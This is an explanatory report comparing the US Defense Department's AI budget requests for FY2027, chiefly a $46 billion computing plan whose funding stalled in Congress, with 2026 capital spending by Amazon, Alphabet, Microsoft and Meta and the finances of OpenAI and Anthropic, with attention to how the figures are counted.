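# Pentagon AI Spending Compared with Private-Sector AI Investment

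## What do the two sides of the comparison measure?

The Pentagon is a common name for the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It has the largest military budget in the world, but it spends far less on artificial intelligence (AI) than the American companies that build the leading AI models and the data centers behind them. The department requested $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together expect $720 to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

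The $46 billion is a request, and as of mid-November 2026 Congress had still not passed a defense bill for the year it covers. The companies have already spent most of their money, with over $515 billion spent in the first nine months of 2026. The companies' total also covers a good deal besides AI.

The four companies are the main hyperscalers, firms that build and run data centers at the largest scale. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent out much of their computing power as a cloud service. Meta has built mainly for its own apps, though it now talks of selling computing power too. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models. The two groups overlap, since Alphabet owns DeepMind and Meta trains its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that rent computing power from hyperscalers and other cloud firms such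 as Oracle. Nvidia supplies many of the chips.

### How Pentagon money moves

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its name from the year in which it ends. Fiscal year (FY) 2027 therefore began on October 1, 2026. Congress answers with appropriations acts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. (It also passes a yearly defense authorization act, which sets policy and often makes the news with a large dollar figure attached, but provides no money.)

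An appropriation gives the Pentagon budget authority, which is permission to commit funds. When officials sign a contract or otherwise bind the government to pay, they create an obligation. The payment, which may come years later, is an outlay. The Congressional Research Service's *A Defense Budget Primer* warns that "the defense budget" can mean any of these. News reports on AI contracts often use the contract ceiling instead, which is the most a contract could pay out and may be far more than the Pentagon obligates.

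Money can take years to move from one stage to the next. A July 2025 law provided $156.2 billion for defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, officials have until September 30, 2029 to obligate that money and until FY2034 to pay it out. Almost a year after the law passed, they had obligated only half, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes that pace. The Pentagon also entered FY2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier acts that it had not yet obligated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

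Discretionary funding comes from the yearly appropriations acts, and mandatory funding comes from other laws. In recent defense budgets, the mandatory funding has come through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending law with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. For FY2027 the Pentagon asked for $1,100 billion in discretionary funding and $350 billion in mandatory funding. The whole $46 billion for AI computing is in the mandatory request, which affects its chances of being funded more than the technical case for it does.

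One reason is that the $350 billion request may not have enough votes to pass. The budget resolution that the House passed in July 2026, a necessary first step, allowed $60 billion for defense, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

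The other difficulty is that Congress often funds the Pentagon late. When it misses the October 1 deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that continues the previous year's discretionary funding. A stopgap does not extend mandatory programs, and it generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs. By CSIS's count, the Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since FY2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown. The FY2027 bill is also late. The Senate's version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 15.

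A mandatory request still matters because appropriators can move items from it into the regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft bill, lists nearly $69 billion of such transfers. But a figure from the mandatory request is at least two steps away from a signed contract.

### How companies count

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Operating costs are the expenses of running the business, including salaries, electricity and rented computing. Adding capex to total expenses can count the same assets twice, because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life and charge a share of it to expenses each year, as depreciation. Alphabet, for example, gives its servers a life of about six years. If it buys $6 million of servers, its capex rises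 by $6 million at once and its expenses rise by roughly $1 million in each of the next six years.

*Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) gives the company's forecast of up to $145 billion in capex and, "on top of" it, up to $169 billion in total expenses. Both figures are correct, but a reader could easily add them and get $314 billion, which overstates Meta's spending because the expenses include depreciation on equipment bought this year and in earlier years.

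In a funding round, investors give a company money in exchange for shares. The headline figure is the money the company receives or is promised, which it may take years to spend.

The largest figures are for purchase commitments, which are signed promises to pay for equipment, power or buildings not yet delivered. Alphabet reported $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capex forecast for the year. They stay off the balance sheet until delivery, and the big buyers do not all count them the same way (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). Commitments become capex or operating costs on delivery, so they also overlap with later years' spending.

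Companies' purchase and lease commitments are a poor match for any annual budget because they can span decades. In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) found about $829 billion of purchase and construction commitments in the filings of the four hyperscalers and Oracle, plus $821 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The terms ran from one to 30 years. Alphabet's next filing alone raised the combined total from $1.65 trillion to $2.14 trillion.

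The two vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| Stage | Pentagon | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Budget request | Capex forecast |
| Permission to commit money | Appropriation | Internal approval, seldom public |
| Signed promise to pay | Obligation | Purchase commitment, or a lease not yet begun |
| Payment | Outlay | Capex or operating cost |

The figures in the last row match least closely, because a company may record equipment when it arrives and pay for it later. Still, comparing figures from the same row is a workable rule. Comparing a Pentagon outlay with Alphabet's $924 billion would break it badly.

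### One dollar, counted several times

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 in OpenAI. OpenAI spends the dollar on cloud computing from Oracle, and Oracle spends it on Nvidia chips for the data center where OpenAI's models will run. The same dollar then appears in a list of AI funding rounds, in OpenAI's operating costs, and in Oracle's capex. Adding these figures gives an apparent $3 of AI investment, or $4 with the contract that OpenAI signed with Oracle beforehand, although only $1 worth of chips has been bought.

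The example is based on real deals. IDC (2026), a market research firm, notes that Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, committed $30 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, and that OpenAI has a $300 billion agreement with Oracle. In *One Dollar, Three Income Statements*, the finance newsletter writer theboringfinanceguy traces the same flow of money and concludes that the industry's totals are genuine and properly disclosed but overlap.

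OpenAI has paying customers as well as investors, so not every dollar it pays Oracle came from Nvidia. Oracle also has to build capacity before OpenAI's payments for it start in 2027. Oracle's capital spending and OpenAI's operating cost therefore fall in different years, which makes the overlap harder to spot in any one year's accounts.

The loop is tighter with Anthropic because some of its investors also sell it cloud services. Amazon and Alphabet do both, according to DW. ProMarket adds that the investor books the returning money as cloud revenue and can also book a profit when its stake in Anthropic rises in value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged the pattern when he announced a round of alliances in November 2025, saying, "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other," according to Quartz.

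The remedy is to measure spending at only one point in the chain. Capex is the sensible choice for comparison with a Pentagon plan to build computing centers, because both sides are then paying for buildings and chips. A lab's operating costs would be a better figure for estimating what it takes to train and run a leading model.

Government totals can also include the same money twice. The Pentagon included $113.3 billion from the July 2025 law in its FY2026 request, although Congress had provided that money as FY2025 funding. Adding the FY2025 law to the FY2026 request would therefore double-count it. The same dollar can also appear on both sides of the comparison. Part of the $46 billion would go to computing that contractors own and operate, and if a hyperscaler won that work, its own capex could rise to supply the computing.

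### Where the figures fail to match

The first problem is that the two sides cover different periods. FY2027 and calendar year 2026 share only three months, and company spending is growing fast enough for the difference to matter. The four hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 84 percent higher than a year before, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. Shifting one side by a year can change the result. Hong compares Meta's capex forecast for 2026 with countries' military spending in 2025 and finds only the United States, China and Russia ahead of it. If both figures are from 2025, Meta's $72.2 billion also falls below Germany's $113 billion and India's $92 billion.

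A forecast and a request are also uncertain in different ways. The hyperscalers' forecasts for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to the present range. Congress can also give the Pentagon more than it requests, as it did by $8.4 billion in the regular FY2026 defense act. But that increase doesn't help predict the outcome of the AI computing request, which depends on a reconciliation law or a transfer into the regular bill.

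The Pentagon's AI spending also depends on what counts as AI. Its $46 billion for computing appears under a heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", that totals $102.5 billion. More than half of that total, $53.6 billion, is for drones and defenses against them, including $14.4 billion for countering enemy drones and $13.5 billion for a logistics network with leased sites and thousands of container platforms. Counting the full $102.5 billion as AI spending would overstate it, at more than twice the computing figure. But excluding all the drone money would leave out $4.5 billion for software and controls that let autonomous machines work together, which most people would call AI.

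The company figures are just as mixed. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent on capex in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. The other $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, which includes warehouses and parcel delivery. The cloud share is not all AI either, because the cloud business also hosts ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet's spending is probably closer to pure AI, because the company says the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure to support its AI investments.

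Analysts do not agree on what belongs in capex either. In July, the data firm FactSet estimated hyperscaler spending in 2026 at about $800 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), that figure includes customer prepayments and finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). The gap between that estimate and $720 billion is larger than the Pentagon's whole request for AI computing, so these totals can support a rough comparison of scale but not a precise ratio.

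### What people use the comparison to argue

Writers cite the spending gap as evidence that companies have more AI capability than the military, that the military depends on these companies, and that the companies can dictate terms to it. These claims are easy to confuse, but the gap is decent evidence for the first and weak evidence for the other two.

Capability depends on the computing power an organization can use today, along with its models, data and skilled staff. Annual spending is only a proxy. Servers last for years, so the accumulated stock matters as well as the latest purchase. It also matters how the computing is used. Meta divides its computing among training models, running its advertising business and serving users, whereas the Pentagon could devote a smaller stock to a few military tasks. Chips, computing operations or electrical power would be a better measure than dollars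 if both sides published them.

Measuring the Pentagon's dependence on a commercial AI model requires knowing which military tasks run on it, how long it would take to replace, and how much worse the work would go in the meantime. The price of a software contract is not a reliable measure, because a cheap contract can create much more dependence than an expensive one. Companies can also depend on the Pentagon, which can be measured by the share of their revenue that comes from it.

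The ability to set terms depends on bargaining power and law. Bargaining power comes largely from what each side can do if talks fail, so a buyer with several good suppliers can push hard even if its orders are small. The federal government also has legal powers that do not depend on the size of its AI budget. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, the president can require a company to fill government orders before those of its other customers.

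## How much does the Pentagon spend on AI, and how much has it asked for?

Public contract data suggest that the Pentagon signs $2 billion to $3 billion worth of contracts described as AI each year, though that count leaves out a good deal of AI spending. For FY2027 it requested $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems. Most of that request is for a single computing plan that Congress had not funded by late November 2026.

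### Five measures

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, FY2025 request | $1.8 billion | Programs the Pentagon identified as AI |
| Federal contracts described as AI, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion obligated | Money committed so far by all agencies, mostly the Pentagon |
| Autonomy, FY2026 request | $13.4 billion | Mostly unmanned aircraft and boats |
| AI and joint command and control, FY2027 request | $58.5 billion | Computing, software and research, plus systems that link the services' sensors and weapons |
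| The Pentagon's share of the same AI contracts | $90.7 billion potential value | The most those contracts could pay out |

The $58.5 billion is about 32 times the $1.8 billion of two years earlier, largely because it includes $46.0 billion for computing, to be spent over several years, and $2.3 billion for command and control. Without those two items, it falls to $10.2 billion, which is still a steep increase if the Pentagon labeled its programs the same way in both years.

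The Pentagon first gave autonomous systems their own budget category in its FY2026 request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The $13.4 billion autonomy request included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Only $1.2 billion was for software and the technology that networks the machines. A drone with a remote pilot may use very little AI, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending.

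The equivalent request for FY2027 is much larger. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Of that, $39.2 billion comes from the drone program in the mandatory request. The remaining $14.8 billion is close to the previous year's figure, so nearly all the growth depends on the same uncertain funding as the AI computing plan.

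The overview book lists the $58.5 billion separately from the drones. The total includes the $46.0 billion for computing, $6.8 billion for putting AI into military platforms and workflows, $2.2 billion for AI research and development, and $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. These add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unexplained. The Pentagon describes the total as AI plus joint command and control in one chapter, but calls all of it an investment in AI in another.

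The total may also be too low. Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) points out that many programs include AI without naming it in budget documents. The headline total also does not show where requests fell. The same article notes that requests for several efforts run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office were smaller than in earlier years.

### Signed contracts

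Contract records give a better idea of money already committed. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution analysis, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts that had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions and took effect from September 2023 to March 2026. The Pentagon had 1,319 of them. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on all 1,743 contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion.

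Most of the potential value is in contracts that let the government place orders over time and settle the price of each order separately. Denford and colleagues describe the Pentagon's $90.7 billion as 98.9 percent of federal AI "spend", which is misleading because the government may never pay that money.

The figures include the Pentagon's share of potential value but not its share of obligations. Other agencies' contracts have a combined potential value of about $1.1 billion, and an agency should not obligate more than a contract's potential value. The Pentagon must therefore account for between $6.1 billion and all of the $7.2 billion obligated. Over the two and a half years of the data, that is roughly $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year.

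The keyword search could make this estimate too high or too low. It counts the full value of a contract even when AI is a minor part of it, and it misses AI work under contracts whose descriptions never use the term. Public records also leave out much classified work, and contract totals exclude the pay of the Pentagon's own AI staff. I would trust the figure only to within a factor of two or so.

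### What the FY2027 plan would buy

The mandatory request has three AI items, which total $48.9 billion. The largest is $46.0 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence". The details are classified, and the Pentagon says only that this item would accelerate "disruptive capabilities". The last $0.5 billion is for "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show how quickly the department can adopt AI. They would automate work that supports cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

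It is unclear whether the two smaller items are part of the $58.5 billion. The deterrence money is too large to fit in the unexplained $1.2 billion, so it must be either in one of the named parts, such as the $6.8 billion for integrating AI, or outside the total.

The case for the $46.0 billion begins with how the Pentagon buys computing now. Its offices buy separate clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, as needs arise. The Department of War calls this approach "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable" in its mandatory budget overview. It proposes a shared system with these parts:

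- **A government-owned backbone** of AI computing for the whole department.
- **Contractor-run capacity**, which companies would both own and operate, for specific needs.
- **Regional computing centers** in the United States and abroad. These would support a "strategic training core" and operations located alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.
- **Tactical units**, which are modular computing centers in containers that forces could use closer to the fighting.

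"Training" here presumably means training AI models, but the description does not specify which models or how large they would be. The cost depends heavily on these details, because adapting an existing commercial model to classified data takes far less computing than training a leading model from scratch. The description also omits the number of chips, the electrical capacity and how the money would be split between government-owned and contractor-owned computing.

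The system would serve the intelligence agencies as well as the military, according to the overview book. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* said the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government. DefenseScoop had asked about the timeline for the data centers and supercomputers, but the official's published answer gave no dates.

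"Sovereign" describes who controls the computers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* argues that government ownership would let the Pentagon run sensitive work in buildings and on hardware it secures itself, with less exposure to commercial providers' vulnerabilities. But the plan also calls for commercial "surge capacity" when demand is high. The Pentagon also intends to keep using commercial models, so it could still depend on companies for those models even if it owned all the hardware.

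### How $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion fit inside $46.0 billion

News reports have given three different prices for the computing plan. The figures are compatible, because the two smaller ones are parts of the largest. An attachment to the mandatory overview divides the money among three budget lines:

| Budget line | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement, Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | Secure data centers and their first chips and supercomputers |
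| Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion | Other infrastructure for AI systems |
| Operation and maintenance, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion | Filling gaps in the infrastructure that supports the plan |
| **Total** | **$46.0 billion** | |

Some of the confusion comes from names that refer to more than one amount. In the overview book, "AI Arsenal" means the full $46.0 billion, but in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), which justify the procurement request in more detail, it means the $29.5 billion. "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure" is the name of both the whole plan and the $4.2 billion line within it. Defence Blog treated that line as the price of the military's AI foundation, although it is 9 percent of the total.

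The $29.5 billion would pay for hardened data centers at several sites, built to the standards required for highly classified intelligence. The Pentagon plans to build the sites at the same time and fill them with GPUs and AI supercomputers. This creates a risk that chips will arrive before a building has power and cooling, and lose value in storage.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's main networks, would receive the other $16.5 billion. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* gives the agency's regular FY2027 request as $6.2 billion, so the AI money would be more than two and a half times that amount. Federal Budget IQ also reports $12.4 billion in mandatory operations money for DISA, which is about $85 million more than the table shows. The difference is money for repairing the agency's facilities.

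Spending on this scale would be new for the Office of the Secretary too. The budget line that contains the $29.5 billion had $474 million in FY2025 and $2.1 billion in FY2026. The AI Arsenal had no funding in earlier years, and the FY2027 request includes no regular funding for it.

The line's regular funding also stays small afterward. The Pentagon projects $1.2 billion in total from FY2028 through FY2031 for everything the office buys through it. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so a government-owned system would need a large second purchase in the early 2030s. The published plan for this line includes no money for one through FY2031.

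### Where the plan stands in Congress

All of the $46.0 billion depended on a new reconciliation law, whose prospects were poor from early on. In June 2026, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were casting doubt on another defense reconciliation bill. Federal Budget IQ found in July that Congress still had no legislation to consider, and warned that requesting the money outside the regular process made it much more likely that "little if any" would be approved.

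The House's July budget resolution included $60 billion for defense, too little to fund the full $350 billion request. The AI computing plan alone would have taken more than three quarters of the $60 billion, and it would have had to compete for that money with munitions, missile defense and other programs in the request.

The other route was the regular defense bill. The Senate appropriators' November draft moved nearly $69 billion of mandatory requests into regular funding, but the large transfers the Senate Appropriations Committee described were not for AI computing: $40.6 billion went to new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile defense program, and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. If all of that money is part of the $69 billion, about $13 billion remains. Even if all of the remainder went to AI computing, it would cover less than 30 percent of the AI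 computing request. The committee also used the draft to add regular funding for drones.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft provides $1,072.7 billion, almost exactly what the president requested for the programs in the bill, according to the committee's explanatory statement. The committee therefore had to cut or delay some programs to add others from the mandatory request. For example, the draft funds several ships in installments, partly to free money for munitions. Providing another $46 billion would have required cuts about as large as the entire munitions transfer.

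The committee's reasoning also favored munitions over data centers. The committee objected most strongly to using one-time money for things the military must buy every year, because manufacturers will not expand their factories without steady orders. It accepted one-time money as a supplement to the annual budget. Data centers suit that kind of funding better than missiles do, although their chips will eventually need replacing.

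On November 23, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). He also expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion than to the Senate's figure. A smaller total would leave even less room for AI computing in the regular bill. The Pentagon could ask again in a later budget, but the FY2027 plan had no clear source of funding at that point.

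### Why approved money can still move slowly

The 2025 reconciliation law is the closest precedent for the AI computing plan. The Senate appropriators' complaint that its money is committed more slowly than regular funds is a little unfair. The Pentagon has more than four years to obligate the money, so obligating half in the first year is well ahead of an even pace. Regular operations money usually expires after one year, which gives officials a strong reason to commit it quickly. The appropriators also have an institutional interest in favoring regular funds, because they write the annual bills, while other committees control the defense part of reconciliation.

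The AI plan could easily move more slowly than that average. Denford and colleagues note that data centers take a long time to contract and build, and often need local approval. The AI Arsenal is also a new program, so if Congress moved it into the regular bill but then passed only a stopgap, the Pentagon would generally have to wait for the full bill before starting it.

Congress divides defense money into accounts, such as procurement for equipment and operation and maintenance for recurring needs like training, fuel and repairs. Officials cannot freely move money between them. Most software that military commands use to plan and make decisions is paid for from the operation and maintenance account, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). The Pentagon's special appropriation for software is still a limited pilot, so a commander who wants an AI planning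 tool may have to give up flight hours or maintenance to pay for it.

The war with Iran made that choice harder. By May 2026, the Pentagon's acting comptroller put the cost of operations at $29 billion, a figure the department acknowledged was incomplete. The Navy's top officer said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training. In early June, President Trump issued two directives telling the government to adopt AI faster, while the account that pays for much of the software was running short.

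On June 24, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defense. The defense portion had $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions, but no dedicated money for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown. Lackey wants Congress to add a budget line for AI software.

Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands and would benefit from such a line, as the article discloses. Senate appropriators offer some independent support for the account of the squeeze. Their draft includes $1.7 billion for an expected fuel shortfall in FY2027, and they describe a growing backlog of deferred maintenance. The case for a dedicated line is weaker, because commands could spend part of the $17.3 billion on software without one, although they might reasonably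 put fuel and repairs first.

The computing plan would eventually face the same competition. More than a quarter of the $46.0 billion is operations money, which a reconciliation law would provide separately from the annual budget. Once that ran out, the Pentagon would still have to pay for electricity, staff and repairs at the new data centers. Unless Congress created another source of funding, the Pentagon would have to pay those bills from its regular operations account, which also covers training and fuel.

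## How much do technology companies and AI labs spend?

The four big hyperscalers can build data centers without a legislature's approval, so they turn plans into spending much faster than the Pentagon does. From July to September 2026, they spent over $210 billion on capital projects, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent labs, pay for their rented computing with customers' fees and investors' money.

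### The four largest spenders

The companies reported their third-quarter results in the second half of October. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 | 170 |
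| Meta | 34.9 | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 |
| **Total** | **210.2** | **over 640** | **720 to 740** |

Fitzgerald compiled the forecasts and estimated the January figure for Microsoft. The October figures match what the companies told investors. Amazon and Alphabet repeated their forecasts on their earnings calls, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave the $170 billion figure on Microsoft's (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

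A company's spending forecast can rise because computing equipment has become more expensive. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the increase to the cost of memory chips, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon may therefore be paying 10 percent more for roughly the equipment it had already planned to buy.

Microsoft's capex forecast fell by $5 billion between July and October because some contracts for extra capacity from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster once that capacity arrives.

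The 2026 totals also depend on a very large final quarter. Alphabet had spent $132.0 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend at least $63 billion more to reach the bottom of its range. Meta would need at least $49 billion, 41 percent more than its record third quarter. The same subtraction does not work for Amazon, because its forecast covers cash spending while its third-quarter figure adds finance leases. (Meta (2026) includes the principal it pays on finance leases in both.)

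The companies have not yet given dollar figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald guesses that the four companies will spend $1 trillion. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, put capex on technology infrastructure at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Otto's 2026 figure is $50 billion to $70 billion above the four companies' own forecasts. The difference could come from other companies or from different accounting, but the article does not list the companies that Otto counted.

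Other firms, including Oracle, SpaceX and specialist cloud companies such as IREN, also build AI data centers. Some of their spending adds to the total, but some would already be counted in the four companies' figures. Microsoft's forecast fell when its suppliers ran late, which implies that its capital spending already includes some capacity that other firms build.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is an example of both cases. When asked in July about a deal with SpaceX, Alphabet told analysts that it was using outside capacity to serve large cloud customers in the short term (Statementdog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). SpaceX also rents computing directly to Anthropic, and the equipment for that deal should be additional to the four companies' spending. Without a breakdown of who rents what, $720 billion to $740 billion is the safest total, though it is probably a little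 low for the industry.

### How much of it is for AI?

The four companies' results give no separate figure for AI, but they contain enough to set a rough range.

The high estimate leaves out Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, which is the easiest part to remove. Amazon said in February that its capex plan also covered robotics and low-orbit satellites. Its cloud business accounted for 65 percent of capex in the third quarter. (Fitzgerald gives 73 percent, which does not match the dollar amounts in the same article.) If that split held all year, about $77 billion would go to the rest of Amazon. Subtracting that from the four companies' midpoint of $730 billion leaves about $650 billion. This overstates AI spending because it counts every cloud server as an AI server.

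A low estimate of the four companies' AI spending in 2026 is about $480 billion. This assumes that their non-AI spending in 2026 equals their entire 2024 spending, which Fitzgerald's growth figures imply was about $250 billion, some of it already on AI. The true figure could be lower only if non-AI spending has grown beyond $250 billion, which seems unlikely, although Amazon's satellites and higher memory prices are raising it.

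The AI share is therefore probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths, or $480 billion to $650 billion. Alphabet's share is likely near nine-tenths and Amazon's near two-thirds.

The companies spend much less than this on training leading models, because they also use the chips to serve customers and run their advertising. In the July call, Alphabet's managers said they allocate computing first to developing advanced AI and then to Search, YouTube and the cloud business, but they gave no percentages. About 65 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. The other 35 percent went to data centers, which can last for decades and would remain useful if demand for AI fell.

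### The labs' revenue and computing bills

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October because US law requires companies to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has published no equivalent. Its figures come from executives' remarks, investors and leaked accounts, so they are less reliable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $11.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) |
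| Research costs | $19.2 billion in 2025, including staff | $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure only |
| Largest fundraisings of 2026 | $122 billion and $11 billion | $65 billion and $81.3 billion |
| Future computing commitments | About $600 billion by 2030 | $475 billion to $750 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier. In the second quarter the company took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Nearly all of its reported $80 billion loss for the half-year came from accounting changes in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Without those changes and other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

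OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

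Some sources still put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, a figure since revised to $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the revision partly to a change in accounting treatment. Both figures extrapolate from a short period, and OpenAI has not yet had $50 billion in revenue in any year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported that the company's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, against costs of $34 billion.

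OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the leaked accounts, which the Financial Times had verified. The payments included $10.6 billion for research and $6.0 billion for serving customers. Most of this was presumably for computing. Microsoft had bought the servers, so the same computing appeared in its capex as a purchase and in OpenAI's costs as rent.

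Anthropic's capex also greatly understates its spending on computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its first-half costs at $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure and $2.4 billion for running models for customers. Its capex in those six months was $482 million, equal to about 4 percent of that $12.1 billion total.

Tully reports that Anthropic has begun buying its own chips for some data centers that other companies run. Chips and related equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, so even a partial switch would move a lot of spending from the hyperscalers' accounts to Anthropic's.

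### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers have paid for most of the buildout with cash from their existing businesses. The usual test of whether a company can do this is free cash flow, the cash it generates from operations minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. As a group, they could still cover their capex.

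Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Microsoft's remained positive, and Hood expects it to stay positive through the fiscal year that ends in June 2027.

A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow, or sell shares. Meta plans a new class of non-voting stock, which would raise cash without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta also has legal costs, including a $10 billion third-quarter charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over young users' safety.

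Companies can also have partners fund most of a data center's construction and then lease the site. Meta has a 20 percent share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners are responsible for the other 80 percent, about $33 billion, and Meta will lease the sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Such arrangements reduce capex now but raise costs later. Alphabet reported that at the end of September it had $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations, on top of its $924 billion in purchase commitments.

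The labs rely much more on investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026, up from the $110 billion it had announced in February. It then sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion when it raised $11 billion in November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that by early December the company had extended the deadline for a $20 billion round at that valuation because it was still short of the target. The $11 billion is presumably part of that round.

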